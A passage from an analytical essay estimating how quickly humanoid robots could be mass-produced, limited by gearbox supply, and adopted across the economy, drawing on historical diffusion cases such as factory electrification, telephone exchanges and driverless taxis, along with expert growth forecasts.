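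Workers look easier to find. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They base these estimates on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to have 500 staff, and at its ratio of staff to floor space, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 workers, although larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people while the factories were being built.

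### Why gearboxes limit output

An electric motor turns quickly but with little force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy weight. A precision reducer, the gearbox between the motor and the joint, lowers the speed and raises the turning force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute with nearly 100 times the turning force, after losses to friction. The gears also have to fit together with almost no slack, because slight looseness at the shoulder causes a larger error at the hand.

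Humanoids typically have 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central gear, carry the load in joints such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave (or harmonic) reducers contain a thin gear that bends as it turns, which makes them compact enough for wrists and fingers.

For each part, the most robots the world can make in a year is

world output of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot,

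and the part with the lowest result sets the limit. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study uses six. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the robot uses four. Both divisions give 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times production in 2025.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
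| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws; lead screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These limits are calculated as if every part went into humanoids. Factory arms and other machines need many of the same parts, so humanoid makers would have to outbid existing customers or wait for suppliers to expand. Tesla's target of a million Optimus robots a year is twice the present limit, if Optimus uses a similar mix of reducers. At 10 million robots a year, suppliers would have to produce more of every part in the table. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

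Strain wave reducers may be scarcer than the table suggests. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Réducteurs à entraînement harmonique* cites an estimate of $681 million for the whole market in 2025. The average price would be only $57 if that market included the 12 million reducers a year that Denain and Rivière assume. Figures in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) suggest a higher price. They put the Chinese market at about $570 million, including 1.4 million units for robots. If robots accounted for half of that market's value, those units would have cost about $200 each. At that price, worldwide sales would be 3.4 million units, enough for fewer than 300,000 humanoids. The market estimates come from different research firms and may not be comparable, but they are a reason to treat the 500,000 limit as approximate.

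Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple robot, and say that hands as complicated as Optimus's could at least triple the number of reducers it needs. If all the extra reducers were strain wave reducers, each robot would need about 56 of them instead of 12, and current output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than the rest of the body, and existing suppliers may not have the equipment to make them.

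### How the limit could rise

Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than computer chips. Their tolerances are in thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept lower profits than the established Japanese ones, and many work close to their customers, so they can test and revise designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

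A forecast for China supports the slower path. Global Times cites the research firm China Insights Consultancy, which expects shipments of harmonic reducers for robots to rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. At 12 reducers per robot, the 2030 shipments would be enough for about 1.7 million humanoids if none went into other kinds of robots.

Faster production methods could raise output further. Makers usually cut reducer parts from solid metal, but the German supplier Schaeffler plans to press them into shape in seconds starting in 2027, according to Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo* (2026). Makers would need such shorter machining times to expand quickly. Schaeffler claims this method lowers production costs by 25% and uses up to 75% less material, though the process has not yet reached mass production.

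Robot makers can also design around the shortage. A robot with simple grippers, which are enough for much warehouse work, needs far fewer small gears than one with human-like fingers.

Politics could restrict supply even where factories have spare capacity. Robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and Musk has named China's limits on exporting them as one of Tesla's unsolved problems. Japanese and Chinese companies also dominate the market for harmonic reducers. A country that wanted its own robot industry might therefore have to build industries for several of the parts first, and the American experience with synthetic rubber suggests this takes years.

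### From parts to an estimate for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to estimate how many humanoids a year manufacturers could be making three years after a shock at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories, leaving about two years of fast growth. They judge 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Reaching 5 to 10 million would require suppliers to expand reducer output aggressively and several waves of factories to open on time. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably simple designs without dexterous hands.

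These numbers are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparisons because parts and factories both have to catch up. The low end is no higher than the 3.2 million that the assumed trend would produce without any shock, so "clearly achievable" here means achievable if suppliers just carry out their present plans. Demand affects the result mainly by leading suppliers to do more than they have planned.

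### A billion robots from car factories

Todd expects costs to fall quickly as production grows. He assumes a price of $100,000 now and a 20% reduction each time production doubles, about what happened with solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, would cut the price to roughly $10,000. If a robot at that price worked around the clock for three years, its hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, before repairs, electricity and computing. At such prices, he thinks buyers would want about a billion robots a year.

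He then asks whether car factories could make that many:

- The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total.
- A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots.
- If factories lost half their capacity in the change, they could still make about 840 million, which he rounds to a billion.

Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He says that a part such as a sensor might become the bottleneck, and that the expansion could take much longer than five years. If makers had to start from 10,000 robots and double output every year, they would take about 17 years to reach a billion.

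The weight calculation does show that raw materials won't limit the first wave of robots, since ten million humanoids would weigh about as much as 530,000 cars. But weight is much less useful for estimating how many robots a factory can assemble. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of 0.09 robots. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure, and would end car production. Tesla is more optimistic about its Fremont plant, where it expects to make a million robots a year in the space that two car models occupied.

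Parts account for much of the remaining gap. A car factory's presses and welding machines can't cut precision gears, and a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output. Batteries would become scarce too. A robot that uses 0.3 kilowatts needs a 1.2-kilowatt-hour battery to run for four hours, so a billion robots would take about 60% of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries that factories now make each year.

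Todd's scenario also allows more time, lasting five years instead of the three in the scenario for 2030. If output reached 10 million a year and then kept growing at the wartime tank rate, it would be 200 million two years later. But going from 10,000 to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year, more than twice the highest multiplier in the wartime table. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up the expansion by a factor of two to ten. His figure of a billion does not depend on this speedup, which the Epoch AI study leaves out.

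A reader of his post argued that final assembly is rarely the bottleneck, because a large factory depends on several layers of suppliers and stops when one of them runs short. The reader compared humanoids to medical robots, which workers build and adjust largely by hand, and expected the move to mass production to take 20 years. The new Chinese lines make that forecast look too pessimistic. The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* reports that UBTECH tests every robot for more than four hours. A line that finishes one robot every ten minutes must therefore have about two dozen in testing at any time, which takes space and equipment but doesn't slow production. The reader's point about suppliers still holds, and Denain and Rivière's estimate of output in 2030 is more credible.

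### How much work the robots could do

Yearly output is different from the number of robots at work. If production grows exponentially from a rate *P*<sub>0</sub> to a rate *P*<sub>1</sub> over *T* years, the number built along the way is

(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *g*, where *g* = ln(*P*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *P*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *T*.

If production rose from 200,000 to 10 million robots a year over three years, *g* would be about 1.30, and makers would build around 7.5 million robots in total. A robot that worked at human speed for 8,000 hours a year would do the work of about four full-time people, who each work around 2,000 hours. The 7.5 million robots would therefore do the work of about 30 million full-time people.

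UN News (2026) reports that 186 million people are unemployed worldwide, or 4.9% of the labour force. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Robots built since the end of 2027 | Worker-equivalents | Share of people with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 8 million | 0.2% |
| 3 million | 3.1 million | 12 million | 0.3% |
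| 5 million | 4.5 million | 18 million | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 7.5 million | 30 million | 0.8% |
| 30 million | 18 million | 71 million | 2% |

Even in the last row, the top of the wartime range, the robots would do only a small share of the world's work. The table's assumptions are also optimistic. If most of 2028 went into building factories and output stayed at 200,000 that year, the 10-million case would give about 5 million robots instead of 7.5 million. If the 7.5 million robots worked at half human speed for 2,000 hours a year, they would replace fewer than 4 million workers.

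The effect could be much larger in a single country. If all 30 million worker-equivalents went to the United States, they would equal 18% of its roughly 165 million workers.

After 2030, how much work robots could do depends on whether production keeps growing. If makers stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted three years, as Todd assumes, the number in use would level off at 30 million, enough to do the work of about 3% of today's jobs. If production doubled every year, robots could do as much work as half of today's employed people by early 2036. At Todd's figure of a billion robots a year, one year's output would add the equivalent of 4 billion workers, more than the number of people who now have jobs.

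These figures also help to judge the timetable in Binder's model, which needs 20 million robots. If output reached 10 million a year after three years and doubled during the fourth, the total would be about 22 million. If output reached only 3 million a year before doubling, the total would be about 7 million, and the shortage would delay his transition.

### Does the work need humanoids?

Those totals matter most if the robots have to be humanoid. The argument for the human shape is that workplaces are designed for people. McKinsey suggests that one adaptable machine might eventually do jobs there ranging from assembling parts to supporting nurses. Like Davidson and Hadshar, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that humanoids will come first and special-purpose robots will follow.

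For mass production, *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids are needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow. A company making a product that requires 1,000 separate motions could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or it could pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each make one motion. If a simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the chain costs as much as ten robots. If each machine also works ten times as fast as a robot, the chain does the work of 10,000 robots, so each dollar buys 1,000 times the output.

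The prices and speeds in this example are illustrative, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to design 1,000 machines. A company that makes a few hundred of something, or changes its product every month, would be better off with robots. AI could make the machines more competitive by doing the design work. *Toward deep automation* cites a Chinese company developing a chess-playing robot, whose arm would have raised the price to about $40,000. The company says AI helped its engineers bring the cost down to $1,000.

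UBTECH's own factory combines the two approaches. According to The Free Press Journal, its humanoids unload, stack and carry materials, but final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless vehicles, lifting aids and rotating tables. UBTECH uses these other machines for the more precise work even though it has good reason to show off its humanoids.

Production of other robots could also grow quickly after a demand shock. Denain and Rivière expect output of 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030 and consider 100 to 200 million drones achievable. They give no estimate for robotic arms, but suggest that output of mature products could double every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, arm production would rise from about 700,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 3 and 8 million three years later, roughly matching humanoids. Arms would compete with humanoids for some gear reducers,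 but a typical factory arm has only about six joints, so the reducers in one humanoid could equip three or four arms.

A shortage of humanoids would therefore slow factories and warehouses less than you would expect from the totals, because companies there can rearrange the work around simpler machines. It would matter more for repairs, care and building work inside existing homes, where people won't redesign every room to suit those machines. Some of that work doesn't need legs, though, and a two-armed robot on wheels could be built without most of the planetary reducers that carry a humanoid's weight.

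## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Once manufacturers can supply robots, firms still have to buy them and reorganize their work. US factories took about 30 years to switch most of their machinery from steam power to electric motors. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans were using generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). But the factory figure measures how much of the work electric motors did, while the AI figure only measures how many people used the technology at all.

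### How to read a diffusion curve

A graph of adoption over time usually looks like a stretched S. Only a few people use the technology at first, then growth picks up, and it slows again when most of those who want it have it. The standard equation is the logistic curve:

share of adopters = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *t* is the year, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the year when half have adopted, and *k* is the growth parameter.

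To see what *k* means, divide the number of adopters by the number of non-adopters. This ratio grows at the continuous rate *k*. It is 1 to 9 when 10% have adopted and 9 to 1 when 90% have, an 81-fold increase, so

time from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ *k*, or about 4.4 ÷ *k*.

If *k* is 0.15 a year, this takes 29 years. If *k* is 0.5, it takes about nine.

A technology takes slightly longer to go from 0.1% to 10% (4.7 ÷ *k*) than from 10% to 90%, so it can seem to make no progress for decades while still following the curve. The roughly 55,000 humanoid robots in existence equal about 0.0015% of the number of people with jobs. Even if each robot did a full-time job, reaching 10% of that number would take 59 years at a *k* of 0.15, or 18 years at 0.5.

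### Electric motors in factories

In 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove US factory machinery, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). A typical engine turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

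Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, notes that by the turn of the century they still supplied less than 5% of factory drive power and only 3% of homes had electric light. Those figures come from David's (1990) history of electrification, which estimates that motors took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. A logistic curve through the 5% and 50% points has a growth rate (*k*) of about 0.147 per year, or 30 years from 10% to 90%. The curve predicts 79% for 1929, close to Devine's figure of 78%.

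Cost was one reason for the slow start. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large plants could still run more cheaply on steam. Power companies often couldn't supply large amounts of electricity at a reasonable price, or at all.

When factory owners switched to electricity, they typically attached a motor to the old drive shaft. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work inside it went on as before. Engineers later installed a motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine.

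The larger gains came from redesigning the factory. In David's account, as summarised by History News Network, steam-powered machines had to stand near the engine, but separate motors let owners build on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of production. Workers could also start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

According to Devine's figures, output per hour of work in US manufacturing grew about 1.2% a year from 1899 to 1919, then 5.6% a year until 1929. In 1929, factories produced 64% more than ten years earlier with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this acceleration to the new electric factories, which saved on buildings and machinery as well as labour. Other changes in the 1920s probably contributed, but the timing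 fits their explanation, since productivity growth sped up after about half of factory power had become electric.

Many factory owners didn't switch to electricity even when it would have paid. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) follows individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds large productivity gains from electricity. It points to finance and infrastructure as reasons many of them went without it. An owner who couldn't get a loan or a power line had to keep his steam engine, even if he knew a motor would be better.

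### Tractors, telephone exchanges and robot arms

Tractors spread in two stages, as the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* describes. Early tractors did a narrow range of jobs in the Wheat Belt, using existing equipment. They reached the Corn Belt after makers developed more versatile models, notably the affordable Farmall of 1924.

Horses disappeared faster from the roads than from farms. According to RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* (2026), they went from the vast majority of road travel to a tiny fraction in just 15 years. RethinkX is a think tank that argues for rapid disruption, so it has reason to choose fast examples. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that a carriage horse did only one job, while a farm horse did many. Robot arms resemble the early tractors, which could do only some of a farm horse's jobs,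 and makers of humanoid robots hope to produce a general-purpose machine like the Farmall tractor.

Farm work changed gradually. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe a steady fall in agriculture's share of US employment, while mechanisation created new jobs in factories.

Automatic telephone exchanges, which connect calls without an operator, took even longer. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Webb, an economist, dates their invention to 1892. The number of human operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and the last operator worked until about 1980. AT&T was a monopoly and could have automated at any time.

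Webb's explanation is that converting an exchange had a high fixed cost. In effect, conversion paid only if

operators replaced × yearly wage > yearly cost of the new equipment.

AT&T automated telephone exchanges in the big cities first and in the smallest places last, because the savings depended on how many operators an exchange employed. If the equipment cost as much per year as five operators, it was clearly worth installing in a city exchange with 200 operators but not in a village exchange with one.

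Webb was speaking from memory, and he counted 90 years from the first machine to the last operator. Any technology looks slow when measured that way. Electrification looks almost as slow by that measure, because some old plants kept their ceiling shafts until the 1960s. AT&T also had no competitor that could take its customers by automating first.

Industrial robot arms had a similar problem with fixed costs. Binder points out that they have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. That was worthwhile for a car plant repeating the same weld for years, but rarely for a workshop that changed its products every week.

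The world now has about one industrial robot for every 720 workers. AEI's *The economics of AI and the impending robot takeover* cites a comparison of 17 countries, which found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to growth between 1993 and 2007. Over 14 years, that adds up to an economy about 5% larger, which is a substantial gain from one kind of machine but far short of an industrial explosion.

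### Driverless taxis

In 2010, Waymo's cars could complete demonstration routes without help, but removing the safety driver took about another 15 years. Infante's *When will AI transform the economy* explains the delay with a simple model of a firm that translates books.

A human translator charges $18,000 for a book of 5,000 sentences. If a machine translates it, a person can check the translation for $6,000 and redo the wrong sentences. The firm can instead publish the machine's version unchecked, but then each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost business. Infante admits the $50 is arbitrary. The table assumes that redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch and that the machine is free.

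| Sentences the machine gets right | Human translator | Machine plus human check | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 |
| 99.5% | $18,000 | $6,090 | $1,250 |

Up to 97%, better software steadily reduces the human work, but someone still spends at least 100 hours on each book. At 98%, the firm no longer needs the checker, and human work drops to zero. Similarly, a taxi company saves no wages as long as someone has to sit in the car, however rarely that person takes over.

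Driverless taxi use grew quickly once the cars could run without a driver. RethinkX cites Waymo figures of about 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026, up from about 50,000 two years earlier. Rides therefore doubled about every seven months, which gives a logistic growth rate (*k*) of about 1.15 a year. If *k* stayed at that level, driverless taxis would go from 10% to 90% of the market in under four years.

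It may not last. Waymo was operating in only 10 US cities. Each new city needs its own cars, depots and testing, and some require a permit. Some human work also remains. A reader of Infante's post noted that remote staff at Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, each monitored 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

Most of the 15 years was therefore spent waiting for reliability, so it counts as time to reach the capability threshold rather than as diffusion. Humanoid robots that need constant supervision have not yet reached that threshold. Once they do, their numbers could grow quickly wherever companies can maintain them.

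### Generative AI

Generative AI could reach users without anyone building depots or new machines. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history. The 62% figure for May 2026 comes from surveys in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* and includes use at home as well as at work.

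Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such numbers are misleading. They argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment, meaning people have access to a technology, is different from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and what for. ChatGPT took a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

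Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Based on firms' plans, 22% would use it within six months. That increase corresponds to a *k* of about 0.5, at which adoption would take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms, more than three times as fast as electric motors spread.

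A firm counts as an AI user even if only one department uses it, and 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. Electrification figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The closest equivalent for AI is the share of working time in which people use it. Narayanan gives an estimate of only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours for generative AI, when 40% of US adults used it. By this measure, generative AI had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1900. The share of work hours is probably higher now.

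The same slides put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply a gain of about 25% during the hours when people use AI, so AI helps its users but changes output across the economy little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds measurable gains on narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence for the whole economy.

Heavy use doesn't always replace workers either. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. According to Prospect, its number of radiologists grew 55% in the nine years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

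### Which delays would capable AI and robots shorten?

High prices kept steam engines running in large factories. High prices would delay AI software least, because the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly each year. Humanoid robots need metal, gearboxes and factory space, so their price could stay high or rise if demand outgrew supply.

Technologies have often needed other investments before they paid off, such as rebuilt factories, rewired exchanges or months of programming. Humanoid robots could help most by reducing the need for these investments. A humanoid that could work a switchboard would have replaced a village operator without a new exchange, so replacing each operator would have been as worthwhile in the smallest office as in the largest. Robots still need some preparation, such as the months Agibot spent on its first workstation at Longcheer, but more capable AI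 could do much of that work.

Owners also tend to keep old equipment until it wears out. A humanoid can use equipment designed for people, so its owner doesn't have to scrap any. But owners may then put off redesigning their factories, which would bring larger gains, as they did when they attached electric motors to old drive shafts. Even so, adding robots to an existing factory would be worth much more than adding motors was, because robots would replace labour, which receives about two-thirds of GDP, rather than just a source of power.

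People take years to acquire skills, but a company can copy a robot's skills to the rest of its fleet as software. The remaining human work, such as repairing robots and deciding which tasks to give them, could still slow adoption. Research described in Chicago Booth Review finds that workers adjusted faster to new manufacturing technology than to computers. Rodrigo Adão, one of the researchers, says the key question for AI is whether it complements skills many people already have or only those of a few. Adoption could be quick if an electrician can learn to run a team of robots in a month, but it would be much slower if every site needed a robotics engineer.

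Better technology does not remove laws or organised resistance. It may increase them, because a machine that threatens more jobs gives more people a reason to oppose it.

### Will AI spread like electricity or like skilled migrants?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI mainly speeds up the first stage. To show how slow the last stage can be, they cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes have become obvious.

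They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, because earlier software had already made those parts quick. In some fields, the extra productivity may cancel out. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer briefs, the case isn't decided any sooner.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) adds that companies keep data in dozens of incompatible systems, that nobody has settled who is liable for an AI's mistakes, and that licensing laws restrict what AI may do in medicine, law and finance. Also, if a system's answers are right 99% of the time but nobody knows which answers are wrong, someone may have to check all of them.

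Binder compares AI workers to skilled migrants. A skilled migrant who joins a company gets a desk and some instructions, asks colleagues when something is unclear, and is useful within weeks, without the employer having to rebuild the office. An AI that could do the same would avoid most of the redesign that delayed the adoption of electricity.

The older cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they are weaker precedents for the kind of AI Binder describes. Factory owners had to move machines, and AT&T had to replace exchanges, because the new technology couldn't do the job the way a person did. Generative AI also fits their view so far, but today's systems are mostly tools that a person has to direct and check, while Binder assumes AI that can take over the whole job.

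Driverless taxis are probably the closest existing case to Binder's AI worker. They use ordinary roads and traffic lights, so cities don't have to be rebuilt for them. The service grew tenfold in two years, which supports Binder's argument, but it operates in only a small number of cities, which shows that even a drop-in worker can spread unevenly.

Skilled migrants also face delays, because they need visas and a foreign doctor may spend years requalifying before being allowed to treat patients. The comparison is therefore a much better guide to how little an employer would have to redesign than to how quickly the law would allow the hiring.

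Employers who are slow to change may also lose out to new companies, which can design their workplaces for robots from the start. Tawil reports that people who expect rapid job losses think competition from businesses built around AI could speed up those losses. Something similar happened when French cotton spinning moved from homes into factories, and much of the industry's productivity growth came from the least productive mills disappearing. Entering a market is harder where a new company needs a licence, a hospital or a national network, and AT&T never faced this kind of competition.

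Narayanan and Kapoor's account looks right for AI and robots that need close supervision, which covers nearly all those in use today. Binder's account is more convincing for a robot that can take over a whole job, especially in factories, where owners could save on wages immediately and redesign the factories later. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

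### Could governments and unions refuse?

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) describe how, since the Industrial Revolution, people have worried about machines taking their work and about what factory work does to those who keep their jobs. Workers' opposition has usually delayed machines or changed who benefited from them, but has not stopped them permanently.

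Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. The law didn't keep cars out of Britain, but Parliament didn't drop the rule for light vehicles until 1896, when French and German companies were already selling cars.

Labour agreements have been better at sharing the gains. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted new machinery in return for protection against layoffs and money for early retirement. This gave existing workers part of the savings. Hand-weavers in the early 19th century had no such deal, and Tawil notes that their wages and employment fell sharply as mechanised looms spread.

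An agreement that protects only current workers may not delay automation much if those workers change jobs often. Webb gives the example of a restaurant chain where half the staff leave within six months. If the chain stopped hiring, only about a quarter of its staff would remain after a year, without any firings. Conflict over automation is likely to be much sharper in a small town with one large employer and well-paid union jobs. Webb says that after big plant closures, people often find new work but permanently earn about 25% less.

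Professional bodies have more power than most unions because they help decide who may practise. Webb expects doctors and lawyers to be quite successful at insisting that a human stay involved. He also doubts that technology can move too fast for the law to stop it, since "you can always pass a bill to say no". Governments can also act quickly. According to Binder, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

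Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but not stop it, because production would move to wherever the robots were allowed. Even an agreement between the United States and China would work only if it covered every other country. In his interview with Moorhouse, he argues that competition makes a policy of slow growth unstable. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years late has a quarter of its rival's production.

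That argument is strongest once production is fully automated. Before then, a country that refused robots would lose much less. If robots added 0.37 percentage points a year to growth, as they did in the 17-country comparison, refusing them for ten years would leave the country less than 4% behind. Voters might well accept that to protect jobs, especially if they didn't expect the gap to grow much faster later.

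Competition also puts less pressure on some industries than on others. A country that bans robots from its steelworks may lose the business to foreign producers, but a city that bans driverless taxis, as some American unions want, won't lose its taxi trips to another city. The same is true of nursing homes, house repairs and much building work. The human shape is most useful in those jobs, so bans on humanoid robots could last longest there.

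## What experts, forecasters and banks predict

Several groups have asked experts how long laws, habits and a shortage of robots would hold back capable machines, which is largely a matter of judgement. The answers differ by decades, partly because they depend on whether the question is when machines will be able to do a job, when firms will use them, or how much the economy will grow.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

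The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them.

Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2098.

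Both dates are estimates of when machines will be able to do the work, so the 56 years between them don't measure how long firms would take to adopt the machines. In the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), respondents are asked when machines "could be built" to do the work, whether or not anyone buys them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the previous survey differently, treating the occupation date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

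Taken literally, the forecasts for tasks and occupations are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each question went to different participants, so individual researchers didn't contradict themselves. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people think of tests a machine could pass when asked about "every task", but picture a whole working day, such as a nurse's, when asked about "every occupation".

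In the 2023 survey, the answers to the two questions were ten years apart for a 10% chance (2027 and 2037) but 69 years apart for a 50% chance (2047 and 2116). The wording of the question seems to matter most when people try to imagine the last jobs that machines would learn.

Researchers' forecasts also keep moving earlier. They gave AI even odds of being able to do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023, which suggests that they have been slow to adjust. The latest survey also predates most of the relevant robot experiments, and it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

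### What economists expect if capable robots arrive

Karger and colleagues came closer to asking what happens after AI crosses the capability threshold. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast US growth, first overall, then assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

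In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, they can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and AI is better than people at most mental work. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario is close to the capability threshold. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

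The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The last column is the most useful because the machines would have existed for at least 15 years by then. The median economist expects them to raise growth by one percentage point, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050. The typical economist gave only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in that scenario. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of growth above 30% after widespread automation, though their estimate covers the period to 2100.

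The wording of the rapid scenario explains some of this difference. In it, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, so an economist who thinks weak links limit growth can consistently expect moderate growth. But the scenario goes further for factories, where robots can perform all tasks in autonomous plants, according to the summary by Karger and colleagues of the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with academic economists. That is close to Binder's starting point, at least for manufacturing. Anyone who accepts it and still forecasts 3.5% growth must expect something else to hold production back.

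Economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, comparing it with electrification, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, energy, chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and robot factories. A shortage of robot factories is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a much weaker one for the late 2040s. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That history is a reason for caution, but it includes no rich country with robots that could staff its factories.

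The economists' employment forecasts also imply that people would keep jobs that robots could do. In the rapid scenario, they expect skilled trades and industrial work to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, and care and service work to rise from 46% to 57%. Since the robots in this scenario can do nearly all household tasks, the forecast makes most sense if customers prefer human workers or laws keep robots out of these jobs.

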